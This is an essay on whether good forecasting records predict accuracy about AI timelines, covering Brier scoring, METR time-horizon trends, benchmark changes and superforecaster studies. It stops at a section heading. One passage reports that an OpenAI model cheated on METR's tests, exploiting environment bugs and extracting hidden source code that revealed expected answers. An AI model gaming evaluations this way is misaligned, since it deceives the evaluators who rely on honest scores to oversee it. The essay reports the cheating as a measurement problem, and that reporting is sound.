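# Do past forecasting records predict accuracy about AI timelines when the process keeps changing?

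## Forecasts, scores and the argument from a good record

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated ability. The ability can be narrow, such as finishing a software task that takes a skilled programmer eight hours, or very broad, such as doing most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, which is one common meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Governments and companies plan around such forecasts years before anyone can check them. Until then, readers tend to trust forecasters with good track records, meaning those whose earlier forecasts scored well.

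Trusting a forecaster's past record is riskier with AI than with the weather. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same from year to year, but AI developers have several times changed how they make systems more capable. A forecaster who understood one approach may know little that helps in predicting progress under the next.

### What a timeline states

A single year is a poor summary of a timeline, which is a probability distribution giving the chance that the ability will exist by each future date. The median is the date at which that chance reaches 50%, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two can differ, which makes the forecast harder to grade. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median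 for an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress once AI does much of the work of AI research) had already slipped to 2028, while 2027 remained his most likely year. Grading him only on the year in the title would therefore ignore the rest of his forecast.

The wording of the milestone matters even more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation needs employers to adopt the machines as well as developers to build them, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute the 69-year gap to how the survey framed the question.

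Some AI timelines combine the answers of surveyed researchers or of users of forecasting websites. Others use an explicit method. Trend extrapolation continues a measured past trend, while a causal model derives the forecast from the supposed drivers of progress, such as computing power and better algorithms.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster who says an event is 80% likely is not exactly wrong if it fails to happen. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of events, which makes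 it a useful benchmark.

Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. A person who believes 80% and says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.20, because the forecast now scores a full point in the one case in five where the event doesn't happen. In general, a person who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

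A good score depends on two abilities, calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of a hundred yes-or-no questions turn out yes, a forecaster who gives 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

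- Anna says 50% to all of them. Her calibration is perfect and her forecasts are useless, and she scores 0.25.
- Ben sorts the questions into two piles of fifty and says 90% to one pile and 10% to the other. Forty-five events happen in the 90% pile and five in the 10% pile. He is as well calibrated as Anna, but he scores 0.09.
- Carla makes the same piles as Ben and says 100% and 0%. She separates the events just as well, overclaims, and scores 0.10.

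The arithmetic behind this is a formula that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, applied to thousands of forecasts about world politics:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n*ₖ the number that share the same stated probability *f*ₖ, *o*ₖ the share of events in that group that happened, and *o* the share that happened overall. The opening term is the calibration error, the term after the minus sign is resolution, and *o*(1 − *o*) depends only on the questions. Carla's score is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25. (Mellers and colleagues report their scores on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, halving the figure gives the 0-to-1 version.)

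Calibration alone is weak evidence that someone can forecast AI well. A forecaster who gives 3% to every startling development that might occur in the next three months could stay well calibrated for years without any idea which one is coming. A raw count of correct forecasts is no better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow impresses nobody, so it is more useful to compare forecasters with each other on a common measure.

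Scores also depend on lead time, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The questions that Mellers and colleagues used stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Even the best forecasters in that tournament did far worse early in a question's life, averaging 0.25 (on the 0-to-2 scale) in the first week and 0.07 in the last. A forecast made in 2026 about AGI in 2047 has a lead time of 21 years, roughly 75 times the tournament's average. AGI would also happen at most once. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody has a track record on the question that people most want answered.

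### The innovations behind recent progress

At least five kinds of innovation have driven recent AI progress, and they overlap in time. First, developers pre-trained larger neural networks to predict what comes next in text, using more text and computing power, and the networks' errors fell in a regular way as the scale grew. These models could still be hard to use. Astral Codex Ten recalls that before ChatGPT a model would wander off from a prompt instead of holding a conversation, and that getting single-digit sums right more than half the time took real effort. Developers then used human feedback, in which people rated or compared answers, to train models towards the answers people preferred, and this produced assistants that follow instructions. Next came reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model works through many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and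 code, and training strengthens the lines of working that succeed. Developers combined this with longer thinking, which lets a model use more computing power on a hard question before answering. The fourth innovation is agents, which use software around the model to run code, search the web and carry a task through many stages. Finally, AI companies use AI in their own research. Sarma and colleagues note that in February 2026 OpenAI already credited GPT-5.3-Codex with an instrumental part in its own creation.

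The size of training runs was a sensible measure for forecasters to track in 2020, but on its own it doesn't include whatever a model gains from longer thinking or better tools.

### The argument from a good record

In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described year by year how he thought AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten introduced his new scenario in 2025 by recalling the old one, declared that he "got it all right", and then listed some things he got wrong. It also mentioned that a co-author, Eli Lifland, is a superforecaster (a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) who ranked first in a forecasting initiative at RAND. The blog's author had helped to write *AI 2027*, so this was partly advertising, but the reasoning is common and perfectly respectable. These people were right before, so their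 new forecast deserves attention. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. This forecaster or method was accurate.
2. The accuracy came from skill, not from luck or selection.
3. The skill covers the kind of question and the lead time now at issue.
4. What the skill relies on will survive the next innovations.

Therefore the new forecasts of this forecaster or method deserve extra weight.

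Accuracy is easy to measure when forecasts give probabilities for clear questions. It is harder to measure for a scenario written as a story, which contains no probabilities to score. Whoever grades it has to decide which sentences count as predictions and how close each must come to count as correct.

If the best scores in one year were mostly luck, the people who earned them should score closer to the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues checked this for the top 2% of their forecasters and found no such decline, although they had also put those forecasters together in elite teams, which may have helped. Selection is a separate problem. Forecasters may pick easy questions, which is why Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. Audiences also select, because the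 2021 blog posts they share in 2025 are the ones that turned out well.

Real skill on one kind of forecasting question can fail to carry over to another. Sarma and colleagues contrast a question about whether an AI system will reach a given test score by a given year with one about when systems will reach human-level general intelligence. A person can be well calibrated on the first and badly off on the second. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* suggests one way this could happen. Forecasters who work on short-term questions may learn that things change more slowly than people expect. That rule serves them well over three months but may mislead them over twenty years, and they may not know they are using it.

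The fourth premise concerns what a forecaster's success depended on: a trend that kept going, a rule of thumb, or an understanding of why systems were improving. Any of these can stop working when the source of progress changes, and the forecaster's record may not show this in advance. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year, where one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. After forty-nine years without a catastrophe, the forecaster who says 0% has a perfect Brier score. If the catastrophe comes in year fifty, their fifty-year averages still barely differ, at 0.0196 for the forecaster who had the odds right and 0.0200 for the one who ruled it out.

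The conclusion can hold to a greater or lesser degree, as the premises can. Suppose a forecaster with a good record gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and a forecaster with no record gives it 10%. Equal weights produce 35%. Someone who finds the argument convincing might give the proven forecaster three-quarters of the weight and arrive at 47.5%, while someone who finds it weak might give 55% of the weight and arrive at 37.5%. Weighting forecasters differently is ordinary practice, and the best algorithm that Mellers and colleagues used to combine forecasts did so. A failed premise doesn't make a forecast wrong. It removes the reason to give the forecast extra weight for the forecaster's record, and the forecast can then be judged on the reasons behind it, which may be very good.

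### A person's record and a method's record

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe in *Forecasting Tournaments* that forecasting competitions can rank people, teams and algorithms side by side. The scores look alike but support different inferences. A method with fixed rules, such as "continue the trend of the last five years", gives the same output to anyone who applies it to the same data. Researchers can quickly build a long record by running it on old data, but they have to avoid choosing the rule because it fits that data. A person's record grows only as the outcomes of their forecasts become known. But a person can notice that something has changed and drop a method that used to work. That flexibility may be the skill one hopes to find, though it also makes it harder to say what the record measures.

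Kokotajlo's case shows how easily credit passes from a forecaster to his model. He made his name with a narrative forecast in a 2021 blog post, but his group's recent forecasts lean on a quantitative model. According to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of that model relied on measurements of time horizon by the research organisation METR. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's measure did not exist in 2021. Kokotajlo has a record of several years while the model's is less than a year long, so a reader who trusts the model because of the blog post is trusting his judgement in building it.

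### Good records that disagree

This matters mainly because forecasters with good records expect different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that a panel of superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will exist before 2100. Their median arrival year, if it does arrive by then, was 2047. For someone who holds both views, the date with an unconditional 50% chance is later still. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

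The nineteen-year gap between 2028 and 2047 overstates the disagreement, because an automated coder is much narrower than AGI. The two camps may be fairly close on software alone, since the superforecasters' median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is also 2028. But differing definitions explain only part of the split. In 2023, Sempere described a closer comparison, between two groups of forecasters who were both good at short-term questions. Samotsvety, the forecasting group he belongs to, was relatively bullish about AI transforming the world, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its existential risk study were more bearish.

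The two kinds of record also have different strengths. Superforecasters have made many scored forecasts, so luck is an unlikely explanation for their results, but most of those forecasts were about short-term world events. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is much more relevant to AI timelines because it was about AI and looked up to five years ahead, but it is a single document without a Brier score.

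## What changes when AI progress changes

Whether a good forecasting record predicts future accuracy depends on what kind of change comes next. People who call AI progress "non-linear" may mean any of five patterns, and a forecaster who handles one well can be badly wrong about another. METR's time horizon, *H*, and its doubling time, *D*, are convenient for describing these patterns.

### Five patterns behind one word

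The simplest pattern is steady exponential growth. If *t* is the time since a starting date and *a* is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon on that date, then

log₂ *H* = *a* + *t*/*D*

When the horizon doubles at regular intervals, it forms a steepening curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one. If it is one hour today and doubles every 200 days, it will be two hours in 200 days, four hours in 400 and 32 hours in 1,000. A forecaster can get this right without understanding AI, by assuming that the trend will continue.

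A structural break is a lasting change in the rule or the parameters that generate the data, and the stretch between two breaks is a regime. Here the parameter is *D*. Suppose it falls from 200 days to 100 on day *T*. From then on,

log₂ *H* = *a* + *T*/200 + (*t* − *T*)/100

Forecasts that still use the old rate will be too low by a factor of 3.5 one year after the break and about 13 after two years. The error grows with the forecast's lead time.

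A sudden jump in level is easier to recover from. One new system lands far above the line, and growth then continues at the old rate:

log₂ *H* = *a* + *J* + *t*/*D*

where *J* is the number of extra doublings. If *J* is 2, the old forecast is too low by a factor of four, and it stays too low by a factor of four. Every later milestone arrives 400 days early. A forecaster who notices the jump can simply move the line up, whereas after a break it takes several new measurements to estimate the new slope.

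The source of progress can also change without bending the line at all. Suppose each innovation adds four doublings in total, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and a new one comes along every 800 days:

log₂ *H* = *a* + Σᵢ 4/(1 + e^(−(*t* − 800*i*)/*w*))

The number *w* sets how long each innovation takes to play out. If innovations overlap enough (*w* = 400 days, for instance), a long series of them adds up to an almost perfectly straight line with a doubling time of 200 days, even though each one levels off. An expert on the current innovation might correctly see that it is running out and wrongly predict an overall slowdown. Someone who knows nothing about AI will do better by extending the line, as long as new innovations keep replacing old ones.

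A trend can stay smooth even as the kinds of things AI can do change. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recalls that Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write out the rules for it. After deep learning disproved that, a popular book described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the systems of the 2010s but not the generative models that followed. A 2016 table of important AI abilities leaves out programming, mathematics and question answering. Erdil concludes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but a poor one for tasks it can't yet do at all.

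In the fifth pattern growth speeds itself up, most plausibly because AI helps with AI research, so *D* shrinks as *H* rises. A simple version makes each doubling take a fixed fraction *s* less time than the one before:

*D*ₙ = *D*₀(1 − *s*)ⁿ

The times then add up to a finite total, *D*₀/*s*. With *D*₀ at 200 days and *s* at 10%, infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of 200 days, would fit only ten doublings into the same period. Something would obviously interrupt the accelerating pattern before the 2,000 days were up.

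Every pattern in the table below starts at a one-hour horizon, and any change happens on the first day. The target of 167 hours is roughly one month of full-time work.

| Pattern | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 200 days | 3.5 hours | 4 years |
| Break: doubling time falls to 100 days | 13 hours | 2 years |
| Jump of two doublings, then the old rate | 14 hours | 3 years |
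| New source of progress, same trend | 3.5 hours | 4 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 3.8 hours | 3 years |

After a year, one measurement isn't enough to distinguish the break from the jump, even though their dates for reaching the target are a year apart. It also isn't enough to distinguish steady growth from growth that speeds itself up. The difference between 3.5 and 3.8 hours is far smaller than the error on any real measurement of this kind.

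METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the S-shaped logistic curve, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and gives almost no information about where the top is. *AI 2027* assumed growth faster than exponential. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR's measure does not yet support that assumption very well, although the same post argues that a horizon defined relative to human reliability supports it better. A slight speed-up like the one in the last row of the table would be very hard to see this early, so past data don't rule it out.

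### A projection from February 2025

METR introduced its measure in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The procedure starts with people. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the task's length in human time, *L*:

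*p* = 1/(1 + (*L*/*H*)^*β*)

When *L* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. In the original data, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's later estimate of its horizon is 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, and METR measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecaster using the long-run doubling time of 207 days would have projected 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or about 3.2 hours, which is too low by a factor of almost four. The faster doubling time of 89 days gives 60 × 2^(346/89) minutes, or about 15 hours, which is too high by about a quarter. A doubling time of 97 days would have matched the measurement.

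METR fitted the 89-day rate afterwards, so nobody could have used it in February 2025. METR (2026) published it on 29 January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements, a week before Opus 4.6 came out. The fit uses models released during the period the projection covers, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but with only six data points that was a suspicion. The comparison is good evidence that growth ran faster than the long-run trend, but it doesn't show that anyone had the skill to forecast it.

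The 12-hour figure is less certain than it looks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistics, a penalty term that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 60-minute starting point does not. If the correction cut the Opus 4.6 figure by the full 20%, the old code would have given 15 hours for the same test runs, which matches the fast projection exactly.

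The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of METR's set, lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model's high scores on them are probably genuine. But using only private tasks would also have been reasonable. The two projections would then be about equally inaccurate, with the slow one too low by a factor of 2.3 and the fast one too high by a factor of 2.1.

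Better results can lower the time horizon estimated from the fitted curve. METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could become much steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

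These problems affect the height of the line more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount changes *a* but not *D*. The line could still bend if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for the easier ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

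### A second measure with a break in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The rise has been steady since then. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's rate since late 2024 as 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one structural break, with a straight-line trend on either side of it.

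A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's chart can describe the same growth. Naam mentions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. METR's figure for the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2023 is 131 days. The match is partly luck, because the success rates and periods differ, but it suggests the two measures are tracking much the same thing.

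Both measures show faster growth from about 2024. Epoch's index doesn't rely on METR's tasks alone, so a real change explains this better than a quirk of one test. Neither measure shows what caused the change. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is an obvious candidate, but higher spending would produce the same acceleration.

### The ruler changed too

Time Horizon 1.1 is a good place to see how much of a trend can come from the measuring instrument. METR increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing or easy to game. Then it estimated 14 models again. The AI systems were the same as before, but the doubling times were not:

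| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimates for the early models fell on the new tasks and estimates for the recent ones rose, which made the trend steeper. One version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The figure since 2019 did not change because METR did not re-test the models from before 2023. It combined their old estimates with the new ones, and reports that the resulting trend looks slightly less straight. Combining estimates from two different task suites can make a straight trend look bent. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but acknowledges that the quantity it estimates has changed a little.

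The new tasks seem to explain only a modest part of the speed-up. On the old suite alone, growth since 2024 was already nearly twice as fast as the average since 2019 (a doubling time of 109 days against 196). The new tasks account for the further drop from 109 days to 89. Comparing "seven months" with "89 days" therefore mixes a real acceleration with a change of test.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, put a number on the stretch. His audit covers 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Seven of his systems have horizons on both of METR's suites, and he fitted a line between the two sets of base-2 logarithms. If the new suite simply gave every model a horizon 20% longer, the slope would be 1. He found 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.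 Dividing the old doubling time since 2024 by this slope gives 109/1.206, or 90 days, almost exactly what METR reports. (The agreement is no surprise, since the same measurements lie behind both figures.)

Costa has only seven systems. The slope stays between 1.13 and 1.28 whichever one he drops, but he estimates that it would take about 31 systems with scores on both suites to detect a 10% stretch reliably. His other example is less clear. It compares six of his systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope is 0.98, which means no stretch, if he compares the log odds of a right answer, but 1.31 if he compares raw percentages. The data are not enough to determine which scale is correct.

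Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI ability has units like that, so any claim that progress is speeding up depends on the scale used. This is correct, but timelines don't always need such a scale. A forecast of when AI will complete a month-long software task needs only a clear task and a date. The objection does count against anyone who claims to have predicted an acceleration in general ability without specifying a measure.

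Costa's audit also shows why the causes of AI progress are hard to tell apart. A causal model needs data on both the computing power used to train each system and the system's capability, but only seven of his 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Companies with closed models mostly don't disclose compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon. If the source of progress shifted from larger training runs to something else, the change would be hard to detect in these records.

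Most of the record also comes from one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which supplies 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Costa calls his collection a sample, not a census, but forecasters do rely heavily on METR. When several of them build on the same series, as the AI Futures Project did, a flaw in that series moves all their forecasts in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

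### Readings at the edge of the scale

The strangest result so far is for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

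METR's usual rule is to count such attempts as failures, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. R&D World lists all three results:

- Counting cheating as failure gives a horizon of 11.3 hours.
- Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

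METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Its post appeared 141 days after the release of Opus 4.6. In that time, the horizon had not grown at all on the lowest figure, had doubled every 55 days on the middle one, and had doubled about every 31 days on the highest. The same test runs can therefore support a stall, a break in the trend or explosive growth. A forecaster who had given 80% to the claim that Sol's horizon would exceed 24 hours would get a Brier score of 0.64 under METR's usual rule and 0.04 under either of the other two, a difference due to the rule rather than the forecaster's skill.

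Part of the trouble is that the suite had run out of hard tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly everything in it, and METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report, a month after releasing the suite. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks in the eight-hours-or-more group, only five have times from people who completed them, and the rest have estimated times. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the true doubling time had dropped to 40 days that summer, METR's chart couldn't have shown it.

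On tests scored as percentages, saturation makes progress seem to slow down, the opposite of what happened with Sol. A system that already scores 97% can gain at most three points, even if it keeps improving. Then developers write a harder test and scores start again near the bottom. Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced one such test, *GDPx* (2026), in November 2026. It covers fields from chip design to finance, and the best model scores 12%. The drop from 97% to 12% clearly doesn't mean that ability fell, but smaller mismatches between an old test and its successor are easy to overlook.

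The software around a model can affect its score as much as the choice of test does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a specialised software layer and 62.7% with the organisers' neutral one. If a chart used the neutral layer for last year's models and the specialised layer for this year's, about 37 points of the apparent improvement would come from the software.

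METR has again been changing how it tests AI models. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks, including a restricted version of an AI research competition and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. The larger update came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to its full title, those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at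 scoring philosophical arguments.

That contrast shows that trends are specific to a type of task. The checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so an innovation that helps mainly with checkable work will speed up progress on most benchmarks more than in most jobs.

### Changes that public figures can miss

A real break can also go unnoticed because the relevant systems are not public. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had unusually deep access to the company. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He points out that someone who looked only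 at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. That reading fails once the internal models are included, and the points look like a faster trend.

The forecast depends on whether the change is a jump or a break. If the trend is now twice as fast, the remaining wait for every later milestone halves.

The evidence has limits. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with its rivals, which would not move the overall frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. OpenAI's data are weaker evidence of acceleration. According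 to the Russian report, OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch's index. That is 17% faster than Epoch's rate, but the ​periods and index versions differ, so it could be a mild acceleration or no change.

The largest disagreement is about work outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of real research tasks its agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Converting Epoch's index to METR's scale gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer.

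A factor of 33 matters less than it seems to, because it is about five doublings, which take less than two years at 130 days each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. That would be a difference in *D*, which would keep pushing the dates apart. But the claim rests on a few months of data, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If people hand over harder work whenever a model gets better, measured success will rise more slowly than ability does. Until someone measures success on a fixed set of tasks, a forecaster could be right about METR's chart for years and still not know how soon AI will do a month of ordinary research.

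## How much a good record shows about skill

A forecaster can score well on a clear measure by luck, so the argument from a good record needs a second premise, that the accuracy came from skill. The best evidence that this skill exists comes from a tournament on world politics, in which thousands of people forecast the same events for several years. AI forecasters have far fewer outcomes to be judged on, and most of those depend on a single factor, the overall pace of progress.

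### Skill that lasted from year to year

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions on topics such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about an hour of training in probability. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and moved them into elite teams.

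*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a review for AI Impacts, cites two figures from Tetlock's book on whether forecasters stay accurate. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If scores were pure luck, the correlation would be zero. At 0.65, a forecaster who beats the average by two standard deviations one year can expect to beat it by 1.3 the next, so top performers should fall about a third of the way back towards the average.

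The top 2% showed no such decline. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper from the project, reports that this held two years in a row. Three in ten of them could still lose their status, because a group's average can stay high while some members drop out of the top. But it is surprising that as many as 70% stayed. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 should leave only about a quarter of the top 2% there a year later. The bell curve may describe extreme scores badly, but the elite teams are a likelier explanation. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that grouping the best forecasters hugely boosted their accuracy. Tetlock said in a 2015 class that the project attracted better forecasters than its rivals, but that this wasn't the biggest factor in its win. The superforecasters' second-year results therefore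 measure their earlier skill plus whatever the elite teams added.

Mellers and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they left the elite teams out of their main analysis. They studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. People had attempted 15 of those questions on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart. People who did well on questions about one region of the world also tended to do well on questions about others.

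Some of this consistency came from the experiment itself, since many people kept the same team or training condition in both years. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with teamwork and 0.17 with training. Squaring and adding these correlations suggests that the two treatments explain about 12% of the differences between people, so most of the consistency has some other source. Kokotajlo adds that the year-to-year figure may understate how predictable accuracy is, because the forecasters were volunteers and some presumably stopped following the news after having a baby or changing jobs.

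The second premise is well supported for short-term world events. It is also useful in practice, because the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more to its combined accuracy than the method used to combine their answers (Atanasov, 2023).

### How many questions it takes

The tournament could detect skill because people answered so many questions. Those in the two-year study attempted 121 on average, or about 60 a year. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the expected correlation between two records of *k* questions each:

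*R* = *kc*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Here *c* is the correlation between one person's results on any two questions. If records of 60 questions correlate at 0.65, *c* is only 0.03. We can therefore learn very little about someone's skill from a single question, and we learn more only slowly as they answer more questions.

| Questions in each record | Expected correlation between the records |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 |
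| 25 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 121 | 0.79 |

These figures are rough. Mellers and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.88 for the full two years, and using that number as the starting point would raise the ten-question figure to about 0.38. Even then, ten questions would be a poor test of skill. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, suggested that a forecaster who answers about 50 questions in a year gets reasonable feedback on their accuracy, which is consistent with the table.

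### Ten forecasts about one thing

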